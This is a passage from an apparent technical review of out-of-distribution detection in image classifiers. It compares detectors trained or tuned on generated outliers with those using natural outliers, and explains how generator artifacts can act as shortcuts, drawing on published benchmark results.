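Measuring an interaction requires natural outliers, which the generated ones were supposed to replace, but the natural set can be much smaller than a full test set. With 200 natural outliers, 10,000 images in each of the other groups and a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the interaction is about 0.07. That is small enough to detect any of the interactions in the table above, but 200 images are only enough to check a few novel classes.

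### Detector scores on generated images of known classes

In *Expecting The Unexpected*, Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023) measured the generator effect for many detectors, with ImageNet as ID data. For each of ImageNet's thousand classes, they generated 25 images with BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet, and 25 with Stable Diffusion, prompted with the class name. These images were part of a benchmark that also covers blurred photographs, adversarial attacks and other changes.

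They tested two classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT). The table gives the AUROC of nine detectors on the generated known classes. The same detectors' scores on OpenImage-O, in which Bitterwolf and colleagues found few known objects, show how well they detect natural novel classes.

| Detector | BigGAN, ResNet-50 | Stable Diffusion, ResNet-50 | OpenImage-O, ResNet-50 | BigGAN, ViT | Stable Diffusion, ViT | OpenImage-O, ViT |
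|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 41.37 | 69.81 | 84.85 | 54.81 | 74.74 | 92.99 |
| Energy | 42.35 | 73.08 | 89.03 | 54.80 | 77.02 | 97.26 |
| ODIN | 44.46 | 78.51 | 88.26 | 49.19 | 76.28 | 93.85 |
| GradNorm | 75.65 | 55.49 | 84.79 | 73.79 | 70.59 | 94.53 |
| DICE | 51.23 | 67.63 | 88.25 | 86.29 | 69.39 | 63.67 |
| ViM | 32.46 | 74.06 | 88.05 | 46.87 | 75.15 | 97.07 |
| Mahalanobis, first block | 38.25 | 74.11 | 61.70 | 49.04 | 60.79 | 53.68 |
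| Mahalanobis, last layer | 38.95 | 71.86 | 69.32 | 53.61 | 84.35 | 98.22 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 40.65 | 81.12 | 72.81 | 54.09 | 90.81 | 89.88 |

GradNorm measures how strongly the network's weights would have to change to make its prediction uniform. DICE computes the energy after dropping the less important weights of the last layer. ViM combines the energy with a measure of how far the features lie outside the main directions of the training features.

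If detectors responded only to novel classes, all the BigGAN and Stable Diffusion values would be near 50%. On the ResNet-50, however, all three Mahalanobis scores separate Stable Diffusion images of known classes from in-distribution photographs better than they separate OpenImage-O's photographs of novel classes.

The early layers seem to matter here, as one would expect if generators leave traces in texture. When the detector uses all layers of the ViT instead of only the last, it becomes more sensitive to the generator and less sensitive to novelty. Its Mahalanobis AUROC rises from 84.35% to 90.81% on Stable Diffusion but falls from 98.22% to 89.88% on OpenImage-O.

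BigGAN images have the opposite effect on most detectors. With the ResNet-50, 12 of the 17 existing detectors that Guille-Escuret and colleagues tested have an AUROC below 50%, which means they tend to rate BigGAN images as more typical than real photographs. The ResNet-50 also classifies 88.61% of the BigGAN images correctly, compared with 74.2% of photographs. A GAN trained on ImageNet with class labels probably generates clear, typical examples and leaves out the cluttered or badly lit pictures in the real data.

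The paper's main results average the two generators, which hides these opposite effects. ViM's average on the ResNet-50 is close to chance at 53.26%, but its scores are 32.46% on one generator and 74.06% on the other. Researchers who measure a generator effect should therefore report each generator separately.

Some of the Stable Diffusion effect may be due to novelty. The ResNet-50 labels only 47.38% of these images correctly and the ViT only 55.77%. Style may partly explain this, but a class name can also mislead the generator. ImageNet's "kite" is a bird of prey, and a prompt with that word may well produce the toy. Guille-Escuret and colleagues do not describe any step that equalises file compression or original image size, so the values include any effect of file handling.

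The benchmark has no generated novel classes, so it can't show whether there is an interaction. But it allows a prediction of what would happen without one. If all groups have normal scores with equal variance and the effects simply add, the AUROC for generated novel images follows from the other two:

$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{GN}) = \Phi^{-1}(A_{RN}) + \Phi^{-1}(A_{GK})$$

Here each $A$ is the AUROC of a group against real known images. With the ResNet-50, MSP and GradNorm have nearly equal AUROCs on OpenImage-O, at 84.85% and 84.79%. For novel classes from a generator that shifts scores as BigGAN does, the formula predicts 79% for MSP and 96% for GradNorm. For a generator that shifts scores as Stable Diffusion does, it predicts 94% for MSP and 88% for GradNorm. These estimates are rough because real scores are seldom normally distributed, but they suggest that when two detectors tie on natural outliers,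 the choice of generator could determine which does better on generated ones.

### Why detectors react differently

An artifact affects a detection score by changing the classifier's features or logits, and each score ignores some of these changes. Suppose a classifier with three classes outputs logits of 6, 1 and 0. Its maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 0.991 and its energy is −6.01. A lower MSP or a higher energy makes an input more likely to be flagged as an outlier. If an artifact lowers every logit by 2, the MSP is still 0.991 but the energy rises to −4.01. If the artifact instead halves every original logit, the MSP falls to 0.883 and the energy rises to −3.12, so both scores move toward the outlier range.

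An artifact can also change the features without changing the logits, as the faint grid did in the earlier example. A ResNet-50 for ImageNet has 2,048 features and 1,000 logits, and its last layer maps the features linearly to the logits. The features can therefore change in at least 1,048 independent directions without affecting MSP or energy.

Like the Mahalanobis distance, the nearest-neighbour score responds to those directions, but it ignores the length of the feature vector because it first scales each vector to length 1. For example, (3, 4) and (1.5, 2) both become (0.6, 0.8). If low contrast in generated images halves all their features, this score stays the same, while the Mahalanobis distance usually changes.

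| Change caused by the artifact | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All logits fall by the same amount | No effect | Rises | Usually changes | Usually changes |
| Feature vector becomes shorter, same direction | Usually changes | Usually changes | Usually changes | No effect |
| Features shift in a direction the last layer ignores | No effect | No effect | Changes | Usually changes |

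In the ImageNet results, MSP and energy differ by less than 4 points on every generated set, so the artifacts of BigGAN and Stable Diffusion don't seem to shift all logits together by much. These two scores differ more from those that use features or gradients.

Radar images are a clearer case of features moving while the predicted class stays the same. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) used measured radar images of ten kinds of object and simulated images of the same objects. They trained networks on simulated images with heavy random noise added, because this made them better at classifying measured images. They then used the nearest-neighbour score with $k = 1$ and a threshold that accepts 99% of noisy simulated images.

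All the test images in the next table belong to known classes. The ranges cover four networks that differ only in their random starting weights.

| Test images | Flagged as outliers | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise | 1.3–1.6% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Measured | 16–32% | 69–87% |

The detector flags about half or more of the clean simulated images, even though the networks classify these images very well and label 92 to 98% of the flagged ones correctly. It flags fewer of the measured images, which come from a real sensor. Their background noise may make them more similar to the noisy training data. An image's closeness to the ID data in a feature space thus depends on how the training set was prepared as well as on whether the image is real.

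The detector flags between 48% and 92% of clean simulations across the four networks, although they share the same architecture and training data, so the generator effect for a feature-distance score needs to be measured on several trained networks. Rainey and colleagues don't report softmax or energy scores, and a correct label can come with low confidence, so the experiment doesn't show how detectors that use those scores would have reacted.

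### A generator effect near zero with a large interaction

*Beyond Perceptual Distance* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports data on all four groups. Its detector, DDR, adds noise to an input image and uses a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet to remove it. DDR then compares the original and regenerated images inside an ImageNet classifier. If the input belongs to a known class, the two should be similar. If it belongs to a novel class, the diffusion model should turn it into something more like its training images, so the two should differ.

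To check this idea, Fang and colleagues plotted the energy, softmax entropy and features of ImageNet photographs, iNaturalist photographs (the outliers), and regenerated versions of both. The original and regenerated ImageNet photographs largely overlap in both energy and entropy. But the regenerated outliers score much closer to ID images than the original outliers do. The generator effect on energy is therefore small, and the interaction is clearly negative. The paper shows this in histograms but does not quantify the overlap.

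This diffusion model's outliers would look far too much like ID data, even though the model doesn't change the energy score on the known classes. A researcher who looked only at those classes would wrongly conclude that the outliers need no correction. If regenerated outliers scored exactly like ID images, the interaction would cancel the whole novelty effect, and the same-source AUROC would be 50% however well the detector works on natural outliers.

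This interaction comes more from changes in image content than from traces left by the generator. In one of the paper's examples, a cockatiel was regenerated as a hamster, which is an ImageNet class. The design encourages such changes because the diffusion model was trained only on ImageNet and the classifier's prediction for the input guides the regeneration. Stable Diffusion was trained on a much wider range of images and should be less likely to turn a cockatiel into a hamster, so its interaction may be smaller.

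A small generator effect on energy is also weak evidence about the effect on other scores. Fang and colleagues found that the features of known images and their regenerations lie close together in a two-dimensional map. But such a map can miss a shift along a direction in which ID images barely vary, and the Mahalanobis distance would magnify that shift. The paper's ablation results may reflect such shifts. When Fang and colleagues kept only the main directions of the training features and logits for the regenerated images, DDR's average AUROC on four natural outlier sets rose from 80.51% to 84.70%. They say this step removes generation artifacts, among other things.

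The overlap also applies to groups of images rather than individual ones. On the same four sets, scoring each image by the ratio between its energy and its regeneration's energy gave an average AUROC of 71.80%, slightly below the 73.35% for ordinary energy. Regeneration probably raises the energy of some images and lowers it for others, and these changes cancel in a histogram.

### A same-source comparison with BigGAN

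Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, ran a same-source comparison for detectors based on generative models. The simplest detector, a likelihood test, flags images to which the model assigns a low probability. Their own white noise test predicts each pixel value from earlier ones, subtracts the prediction and checks whether the remaining errors are correlated.

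They first compared different natural collections, such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The white noise test had the best average rank with all four generative models, and the likelihood test had the worst. But the white noise test reached an AUROC of 95% even with a simple linear model, using CIFAR-10 as ID data and SVHN as outliers. They concluded that the collections differ in low-level statistics, and that such comparisons are weak evidence of how well a method detects new content.

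The next experiments used ID images and outliers from more similar sources. With outliers from CIFAR-100, which is drawn from the same image collection as CIFAR-10, the linear version of the white noise test fell to 60%. In another experiment, BigGAN generated both the outliers, which were images of two ImageNet classes, and the ID images, which were blends between those classes. For three of the four models, the likelihood test then ranked first or tied for first.

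The ranking of the detectors therefore changed when the in-distribution images and the outliers had the same source. But the content changed too, since a blend of two classes differs less from those classes than a CIFAR-10 photograph does from a house number. Wang and colleagues could not separate the two causes, because that would require photographs with the same content as the BigGAN images, and a blend of two ImageNet classes can't be photographed.

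## Training a detector on generated or natural outliers

Outlier exposure can teach a detector to use an artifact as a shortcut, even if the artifact barely changes the scores of a detector that is already trained. To measure the harm directly, researchers can train the same network once on generated outliers and once on natural ones, then test both versions on natural outliers that neither has seen. Researchers have done this several times and reached different conclusions, partly because the natural sets they chose range from pictures of house numbers to millions of photographs of many subjects.

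### GAN images and photographs from the web

The 2018 boundary GAN paper reported that, for CIFAR classifiers, the GAN's images could be better training outliers than a natural set such as SVHN. That year, Hendrycks and colleagues compared the method with a much broader natural set, 80 Million Tiny Images, which contains 32-pixel pictures from the web. They used the published code to train a Wide Residual Network together with the GAN, then fine-tuned that network by outlier exposure on the web pictures. The detector is MSP throughout, FPR95 counts outliers as positives, and the values are averages over all test sets.

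| ID data | Metric | No outliers | GAN outliers | GAN outliers, then photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 88.1 | 89.6 | 97.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | FPR95 | 32.3 | 37.3 | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 67.2 | 69.3 | 77.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | FPR95 | 66.6 | 66.2 | 49.0 |

The GAN images raise AUROC by about 2 points, and the photographs raise it by about 8 more. But on CIFAR-10, the GAN images worsen FPR95 by 5 points.

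The last column doesn't isolate the effect of the photographs, because that network had already trained with the GAN. The closest comparison is a separate experiment in the same paper, in which a narrower version of the network was trained normally and then trained further with photographs as the only outliers. Its AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% on CIFAR-100. Photographs alone were enough for a large gain, so the GAN stage probably contributed little. The networks and their starting points differ too much to tell whether the GAN stage did any harm.

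The number of outlier images doesn't explain the gap. Fine-tuning was brief and typically used around 1% of the 80 million photographs, and a set of 50,000 worked almost as well. The GAN can generate as many images as training requires.

The source of the images may matter more. CIFAR's images come from 80 Million Tiny Images, so Hendrycks and colleagues had to remove them before using the collection as outliers. The remaining images had the same size and processing history as the ID data, so the network had little to learn from except content. The GAN images lacked this advantage. Few other classifiers have a pool of natural outliers so well matched to their training data, so this result probably overstates how well natural outliers work in general.

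Hendrycks and colleagues also tested the GAN under harder conditions than in the original work, where its creators had tuned a new classifier and GAN for each test set using samples from that set. Hendrycks and colleagues kept the default settings and used a single model for every test set, which is closer to real use, where nobody knows the outliers in advance.

The boundary GAN did even worse in later tests. Du and colleagues included it as a baseline with a ResNet-34 classifier. On CIFAR-100, its average AUROC was 69.21%, compared with 76.45% for MSP, which uses no outliers, and classification accuracy fell from 79.04% to 70.12%. On ImageNet-100, which contains 100 of the ImageNet classes, AUROC fell from 90.01% to 66.98%.

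Hendrycks and colleagues also tried the easiest outliers to generate, ID photographs with added noise. The classifier quickly memorised the statistical pattern of the noise and was no better than before at detecting new outliers. It learned this shortcut because a noisy photograph of a dog still shows a dog, which left only the noise to separate the outliers from the ID data.

### Diffusion images and 300,000 photographs

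Dream-OOD generates outliers with a diffusion model, whose images look far better than those from a 2018 GAN. Du and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 with 100,000 Dream-OOD images as outliers, and compared it with the same network trained with 300K Random Images instead, a natural set without CIFAR-100 classes. The table gives averages over five natural test sets, and FPR95 treats ID images as positives.

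| Training outliers | Number | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, energy score | 0 | 80.19 | 77.07 |
| 300K Random Images | 300,000 | 54.32 | 91.34 |
| Dream-OOD | 100,000 | 40.31 | 90.15 |

Du and colleagues conclude that their generated images can match or outperform real outliers. Training on the generated images gives results that are 14 points better on FPR95 but 1 point worse on AUROC. The two metrics can disagree when one detector is very good on some outliers and poor on others. Suppose detector A scores 60% of the outliers above every ID image and cannot tell the other 40% from ID data. Its FPR95 is 38% and its AUROC is 80%. Detector B scores all outliers moderately higher than ID images, with normal distributions about 1.5 standard deviations apart, which gives an FPR95 of 54% and an AUROC of 86%. Which detector is preferable depends on whether the system will run at the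 threshold used for FPR95, where 95% of ID images are accepted.

Dream-OOD's results are uneven. Its FPR95 is 1.10% on iSUN, 24.25% on LSUN, 46.60% on Textures, 58.75% on SVHN and 70.85% on Places365. Both iSUN and Places365 consist of scene photographs, so content alone is unlikely to explain the 70-point difference between them. Resizing could, as with the old LSUN and Tiny ImageNet files. The iSUN photographs and the Dream-OOD images both had to be shrunk to 32 pixels, and if this left the same trace in both sets, the network may have learned to detect it. Repeating the test with cleanly resized scenes would settle whether it did. Without iSUN, Dream-OOD's average FPR95 rises to 50.1%. Du and colleagues give only averages for the natural training outliers, so we can't tell how much of Dream-OOD's 14-point lead comes from iSUN.

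A second experiment in the same paper varies what the generator produces. Every row below uses the same diffusion model and the same number of images.

| Source of the embedding | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, AUROC | ImageNet-100, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name with random noise | 45.33 | 88.83 | 89.91 |
| Class name with learned noise | 48.05 | 87.72 | 91.45 |
| Average of two class names | 43.36 | 87.09 | 90.82 |
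| Names of other classes | 49.89 | 85.87 | 87.84 |
| Dream-OOD | 40.31 | 90.15 | 92.02 |

All these images went through the same decoder, so a decoder trace can't easily explain the differences between the rows. Surprisingly, the images generated from the names of other classes were the least useful, although they show novel classes most clearly. On ImageNet-100, the detector trained with them did slightly worse than the energy score without any training outliers, which reached 89.46%. Du and colleagues argue that outliers close to the boundary of the ID data shape the classifier more than arbitrary new objects do.

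The gain from averaging class names is harder to explain. This method raised AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 77% to 87%, even though it often produces images that still show a known class, so new content can't account for all of the gain. The network may have learned something about style or processing that natural outliers share, or the gain may come partly from the detector, since Du and colleagues replace the plain energy score with a small trained network that takes the energy as its input.

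### Generated images and narrow natural sets

Mukhoti and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-100, using their near-OOD GAN images, SVHN and CIFAR-10 in turn as outliers. The values are AUROC on Tiny ImageNet, which they kept for testing.

| Training outliers | ResNet-50 | Wide Residual Network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.52 | 81.84 |
| SVHN | 80.02 | 82.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.11 | 82.98 |
| Generated near-OOD images | 84.40 | 85.63 |

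The generated images also did best when the test set was SVHN or CIFAR-10, and they lowered classification accuracy by less than 1 point. If the Tiny ImageNet test set still contained the classes it shares with CIFAR-100, which make up about 25% of it, the highest possible AUROC was about 87.5%. The wide network would then already be close to that limit, and the table would understate the differences.

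However, the natural sets in this comparison are weak, because SVHN shows only digits and CIFAR-10 has only ten classes. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that using CIFAR-10 as the outliers hardly helps a CIFAR-100 classifier. They also measured the effect of variety by exposing a CIFAR-10 classifier to 10, 30 or 50 classes from CIFAR-100. The area under the precision-recall curve, which averages the share of flagged images that are outliers, was 78.5%, 85.1% and 85.3% respectively. A random detector would get about 17% in their tests. The experiment by Mukhoti and colleagues therefore shows an advantage for generated images only over narrow natural sets.

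The results from Mukhoti and colleagues also show that a useful training outlier doesn't have to depict anything real. Their near-OOD images for ImageNet contain patches of known classes in an odd order, and a person can't recognise an object in them. This may help training, because if each patch looks like ID data, the network can't rely much on local texture and has to learn how the parts of an object fit together. Mukhoti and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

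### RODEO and Generative Outlier Exposure

The most recent of these comparisons, *RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2024), studies detectors that must withstand adversarial attacks, in which someone changes each pixel by a tiny amount so that the detector mistakes an outlier for an ID image or the reverse. Adversarial training prepares a network for these attacks by applying them to its training images as it learns.

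Mirzaei and colleagues first replaced the training outliers of two existing detectors, ALOE and ATD, swapping Tiny ImageNet for SVHN, MNIST or random noise. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as test outliers, detection became notably worse, especially under attack. They attribute this to all three replacements being further from CIFAR-10 than Tiny ImageNet is. Two of the three are natural sets, so the experiment compares near and far outliers rather than generated and natural ones.

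RODEO generates near outliers from in-distribution photographs. It looks up words close in meaning to the name of a known class, such as "nail" for "screw", and adds phrases for damaged versions, such as "broken screw". It then adds noise to a photograph of the known class, and a diffusion model removes the noise while CLIP steers the result toward one of these words or phrases. The process starts 30 to 60% of the way into the noise schedule, so part of the original picture survives. A final filter discards images that CLIP still matches to the known class.

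The experiments in the table use the same adversarial training and differ only in the set of training outliers. One alternative set comes from Generative Outlier Exposure (GOE), a 2022 method by Kirchheim and Ortmeier that draws unlikely samples from a pre-trained GAN. In each test, one class of the dataset is ID and the rest are outliers. MVTec-AD contains photographs of industrial products, with defective items as the outliers. The table shows AUROC, with one column for each set.

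| Dataset | Attack | Random noise | ImageNet photographs | GOE | Dream-OOD | RODEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No | 64.4 | 87.3 | 67.4 | 58.2 | 87.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 15.2 | 69.3 | 38.0 | 24.7 | 70.2 |
| MNIST | No | 60.1 | 90.0 | 80.3 | 80.5 | 99.4 |
| MNIST | Yes | 11.6 | 42.8 | 58.3 | 51.4 | 94.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | No | 62.7 | 93.0 | 63.7 | 66.8 | 95.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 15.0 | 82.0 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 87.2 |
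| MVTec-AD | No | 41.9 | 64.6 | 62.8 | 55.0 | 61.5 |
| MVTec-AD | Yes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.0 | 12.7 | 14.9 |

On CIFAR-10, detectors trained with natural photographs and with RODEO's images perform about equally well, while without an attack, those trained with GOE's or Dream-OOD's images score 20 to 29 points lower. On MNIST, whose handwritten digits look nothing like ImageNet's images, the detector trained with RODEO's images outscores the one trained with photographs by 9 points without an attack and by 52 points under attack.

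The single-class design affects these figures because the training outliers can overlap with the test classes. If the known class is "cat", the test outliers are CIFAR-10's other classes, such as dogs and trucks. ImageNet contains photographs of many of the same things, so exposure to it comes close to training on the test classes. RODEO may benefit similarly, because a search for words near "cat" could easily return "dog".

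The design also puts Dream-OOD at a disadvantage. Its encoder learns by distinguishing the known classes, and with one class the loss is $-\log 1 = 0$ whatever the encoder does. Unless Mirzaei and colleagues adapted the method, it had no meaningful space in which to look for outliers. The 58.2% in the table is therefore weak evidence of how well Dream-OOD works for an ordinary classifier with many classes.

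Generated and natural outliers give closer results when there are many known classes. On all of CIFAR-10, averaged over nine outlier sets, RODEO reached an AUROC of 93.2% without an attack and 69.5% with one. ATD, which uses natural outliers, reached 94.3% and 69.1%. On CIFAR-100, the two were within half a point without an attack, and RODEO was about 10 points ahead with one. The methods differ in more than their outliers, and ATD had an advantage because Tiny ImageNet, which it used in training, was also one of the test sets.

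Mirzaei and colleagues also tried to predict which outliers would be useful, using an index that rises with an outlier set's variety and its closeness to the ID data. On CIFAR-10, the index was 3.2 for ImageNet photographs and 3.3 for pixel-by-pixel blends of an ImageNet photograph and an ID image. Training on the photographs gave an AUROC of 87.3%, but training on the blends gave only 59.4%, a difference the index did not predict. One possible reason is that blended images are easy to recognise, so a network can learn to detect blending instead of new content.

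### How training turns an artifact into a shortcut

Mirzaei and colleagues support their preference for near outliers with a simple model in which all data are normally distributed: ID data follow $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$, test outliers $\mathcal{N}(a, I)$ and training outliers $\mathcal{N}(a', I)$. The best classifier for the training data measures how far an input lies in the direction of $a'$ and puts its threshold at $\lVert a' \rVert / 2$, halfway between the means of the ID data and the training outliers. With one addition, the model can also show the effect of an artifact.

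If training outliers lie too far from the ID data, the threshold does too. Suppose the test outliers are 3 units from the ID data. With training outliers in the same place, the classifier misses 6.7% of the test outliers. With training outliers 5 units away in the same direction, it misses 30.9%. An attacker who can move every input by 0.5 units raises these miss rates to 15.9% and 50%.

AUROC, however, doesn't depend on the threshold. In this model it depends on the training outliers only through the angle $\theta$ between $a$ and $a'$:

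$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\lVert a \rVert \cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Distance alone therefore cannot lower AUROC here, but a wrong direction can, and a generator's artifact changes the direction. Suppose the first axis represents content and the second represents the strength of the artifact. Natural outliers lie at $(2, 0)$ and generated ones at $(2, g)$. The table shows results for a detector trained on the generated outliers.

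| Strength of the trace, $g$ | AUROC on generated outliers | AUROC on natural outliers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 6 | 100.0% | 67.3% |

As the trace becomes stronger, the detector relies more on it and less on content, so it does better on generated outliers and worse on natural ones. A researcher who validated only on held-out images from the same generator would choose the detector in the last row, which does worst on natural outliers. Content is equally informative in all three rows, so the drop in performance on natural outliers comes entirely from training.

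The loss that Du and colleagues use makes the risk easy to see. They add to the classification loss the term

$$\mathcal{L}_{ood} = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D_{out}}\big[\log(1 + e^{\phi(E(x'))})\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{in}}\big[\log(1 + e^{-\phi(E(x))})\big]$$

where $E$ is the energy and $\phi$ is the small trained network. The term is low when $\phi$ is strongly negative for generated images and strongly positive for ID photographs. This is exactly the task of a forensic classifier. The only thing that pulls the network toward content is the ordinary classification loss, which it has to satisfy with the same features. Too much weight on the outlier term did reduce AUROC on ImageNet-100, which fits this account, although it doesn't prove that a trace was responsible.

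### Remedies

Which remedy works depends on which simple rules the training data eliminate. As a simplification, images can be sorted by whether they show a new class and whether they contain a trace of the generator. In-distribution (ID) photographs do neither, and natural outliers show a new class but don't contain the trace.

| Training images besides ID photographs | Rules that make no training error | Do they flag natural outliers? |
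|---|---|---|
| Generated outliers | Flag a new class | Yes |
| | Flag a trace | No |
| | Flag either | Yes |
| | Flag only both together | No |
| Generated outliers and generated known classes | Flag a new class | Yes |
| | Flag only both together | No |
| Generated and natural outliers | Flag a new class | Yes |
| | Flag either | Yes |
| All of these | Flag a new class | Yes |

SIO, a training method with synthetic in-distribution data, adds generated images of known classes to the ID side. This prevents the network from flagging every image with a trace, so it has to use content to separate at least the generated images. But every training outlier still has the trace, so the network can learn to treat all images without it as ID and accept a photographed apple. ATOL leaves the same gap and relies on aligning generated and real features to close it.

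Adding generated images of the known classes to the training set does little harm to classification accuracy. When Du and colleagues added 1,000 correctly labeled generated images per class to ImageNet-100, accuracy rose from 87.28% to 88.46%. They measured only accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show whether the added images reduce an OOD detector's reliance on shortcuts.

Editing ID photographs, as RODEO does, keeps the layout and background close to the ID data but leaves the diffusion model's trace. It would be sensible to also run some ID photographs through the same process with their own class name as the target. These images would carry the same trace and could serve as ID training data.

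RODEO's good results may also be partly due to adversarial training, in which an attacker may change each pixel of a small image by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. If a generator leaves a grid 4 levels strong, the attacker can erase it from an outlier or add it to an ID photograph, so a network that relied on the grid would fail in training. Adversarial training thus discourages shortcuts based on faint pixel patterns, though not those based on framing or style. RODEO's comparison of outlier sets may therefore understate how much artifacts harm ordinary training. Adversarial training also weakens detection on unaltered images, which Mirzaei and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

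The most direct remedy is to add natural outliers to the training set, which eliminates both rules that would accept a photographed apple. The detector may still flag every image with a generator's trace, but this matters only if the system will receive generated images of known classes. The final stage of the 2018 experiment used a sequential version of this remedy and raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 89.6% to 97.2%. Adding a second generator is less effective because its images only add another trace, and a network can learn both.

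None of these experiments shows how few natural outliers are enough when the rest are generated. Hendrycks and colleagues found that 50,000 natural outliers were nearly enough, but they used no other outliers in that stage of training. A useful experiment would vary the natural share from 0 to 100% while keeping the total number of outliers, the network and the resizing the same.

The four groups from the two-by-two design can show which rule a network has learned. If generated and photographed dogs get similar scores before outlier exposure but different scores after it, the network has begun to flag the trace. If the two kinds of dog still get similar scores after exposure, but generated apples score far higher than photographed ones, the network has probably learned to flag a new class only when the trace is also present. A check on known classes alone would miss this failure.

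### Natural outliers that teach the wrong features

Training on natural outliers can also cause a detector to make errors. Hendrycks and colleagues report gains on average, but the effect varies widely between test sets, as these AUROC values show.

| Classifier and training outliers | Test outliers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 80 Million Tiny Images | Random noise | 64.7 | 95.7 |
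| CIFAR-100, 80 Million Tiny Images | SVHN | 71.4 | 86.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 80 Million Tiny Images | CIFAR-10 | 75.4 | 75.7 |
| Places365, ImageNet-22K | Textures | 66.6 | 91.4 |
| Places365, ImageNet-22K | Places69 | 61.5 | 63.1 |

ImageNet-22K covers about 22,000 classes, mostly objects, so a scene classifier can tell most of these training outliers from its ID data by whether the picture shows an object or a scene. That cue works for textures but not for new kinds of scene, such as the 69 in Places69 that are missing from Places365. Because this shortcut comes from the content of the images rather than their processing, careful handling of file formats would not remove it.

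When Hendrycks and colleagues gave more weight to difficult outliers during training, their detector became better at detecting the hardest outliers but slightly worse at detecting noise and similar images.

The results of Mirzaei and colleagues show the same weakness under attack. Networks trained on ImageNet photographs kept an AUROC of 69.3% on CIFAR-10, whose objects resemble those in ImageNet, but only 42.8% on handwritten digits and 0.0% on industrial products. GOE's images did much worse than the photographs on CIFAR-10 but better on digits (58.3%) and industrial products (18.0%). The photographs are equally natural in all three cases, but they have less in common with digits or industrial products than with CIFAR-10. For those two datasets, a generator that starts from the ID data can produce images closer to it than a general photo collection contains.

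## Tuning a detector without natural outliers

Researchers also use outliers to choose a detector's settings, such as $k$ in the nearest-neighbour score, a limit for large features, or which checkpoint to keep (a copy of the network saved during training). They can't tell from ID data alone which choice best separates known from novel classes. According to *MetaOOD* (2024), most ways of choosing a detector without outliers rely on trial and error or rules of thumb.

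### Only the best setting has to agree

Generated outliers can meet a lower standard for tuning a detector than for testing one. Suppose a detector combines early and late layers of a network, and a researcher has to choose how much weight to give the early layers. The AUROC values in this table are invented.

| Weight of early layers | Natural outliers | Generated outliers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88 | 75 |
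| 25% | 90 | 78 |
| 50% | 86 | 73 |

The generated outliers give an AUROC 12 or 13 points too low, but 25% is the best setting on both sets, so the error doesn't affect the choice of setting. Now suppose the generator leaves a trace in the texture that early layers respond to.

| Weight of early layers | Natural outliers | Generated outliers with a trace |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88 | 84 |
| 25% | 90 | 91 |
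| 50% | 86 | 95 |

At 25%, the generated outliers now give almost the correct AUROC. But the trace has moved the best setting to 50%, and a researcher who uses that setting loses 4 points on natural outliers.

In general, let $A_{nat}(\phi)$ and $A_{gen}(\phi)$ be the AUROC at setting $\phi$, and let $\hat\phi$ be the setting with the highest $A_{gen}$. If the difference between the two AUROC values stays within $\delta$ of some constant at every setting, then

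$$\max_\phi A_{nat}(\phi) - A_{nat}(\hat\phi) \le 2\delta$$

Tuning on generated outliers loses the most performance when scores on them are too high by $\delta$ for the chosen setting and too low by $\delta$ for the best one. The loss is at most 1 point in the first table, where $\delta$ is 0.5, and at most 13 points in the second, where $\delta$ is 6.5.

Setting a threshold to accept 95% of ID images requires no outliers, but setting one to catch 95% of outliers requires outliers whose scores match those of natural ones. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, natural outliers had a mean score of 1 and generated ones a mean of 2.5. A threshold of 0.855 catches 95% of the generated outliers but only 56% of the natural ones.

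### Choosing a checkpoint in OpenGAN

A GAN's discriminator learns to tell real ID images from generated ones, so it seems well suited to OOD detection. Earlier attempts to use it this way had worked poorly. Kong and Ramanan (2021) found in *OpenGAN* that it could work very well if they used real outliers to choose the checkpoint. Keeping the last checkpoint did not work, nor did keeping the one with the lowest training error.

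The GAN objective explains why the last checkpoint is a poor choice. If ID images have density $p_{in}$ and the generator's images have density $p_G$, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{in}(x)}{p_{in}(x) + p_G(x)}$$

Early in training, the generator makes many malformed images. $D^*$ is 0.1 where these are nine times as common as real images and 0.9 where the reverse is true, so the discriminator learns something about where the ID data end. If the generator eventually matches the ID data, $D^*$ is 0.5 for every ID image. A photographed apple has zero density under both the real and generated distributions, so the objective doesn't determine its score. GANs rarely reach this state in practice, but their training is unstable, and the discriminator's ability to detect outliers rises and falls.

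Kong and Ramanan tested a version called OpenGAN-0, which uses outliers only to select the checkpoint. One form works on pixels and the other on the features of an ordinary classifier. In the first experiment, they split the classes of a dataset into known and novel ones. With six known CIFAR classes and four novel ones, the selected feature discriminator reached an AUROC of 97.3%, compared with 75.7% for MSP. With 20 known Tiny ImageNet classes and 180 novel ones, the figures were 90.7% and 57.7%. These results are somewhat optimistic, because they used the same outliers to select the checkpoint and to evaluate it.

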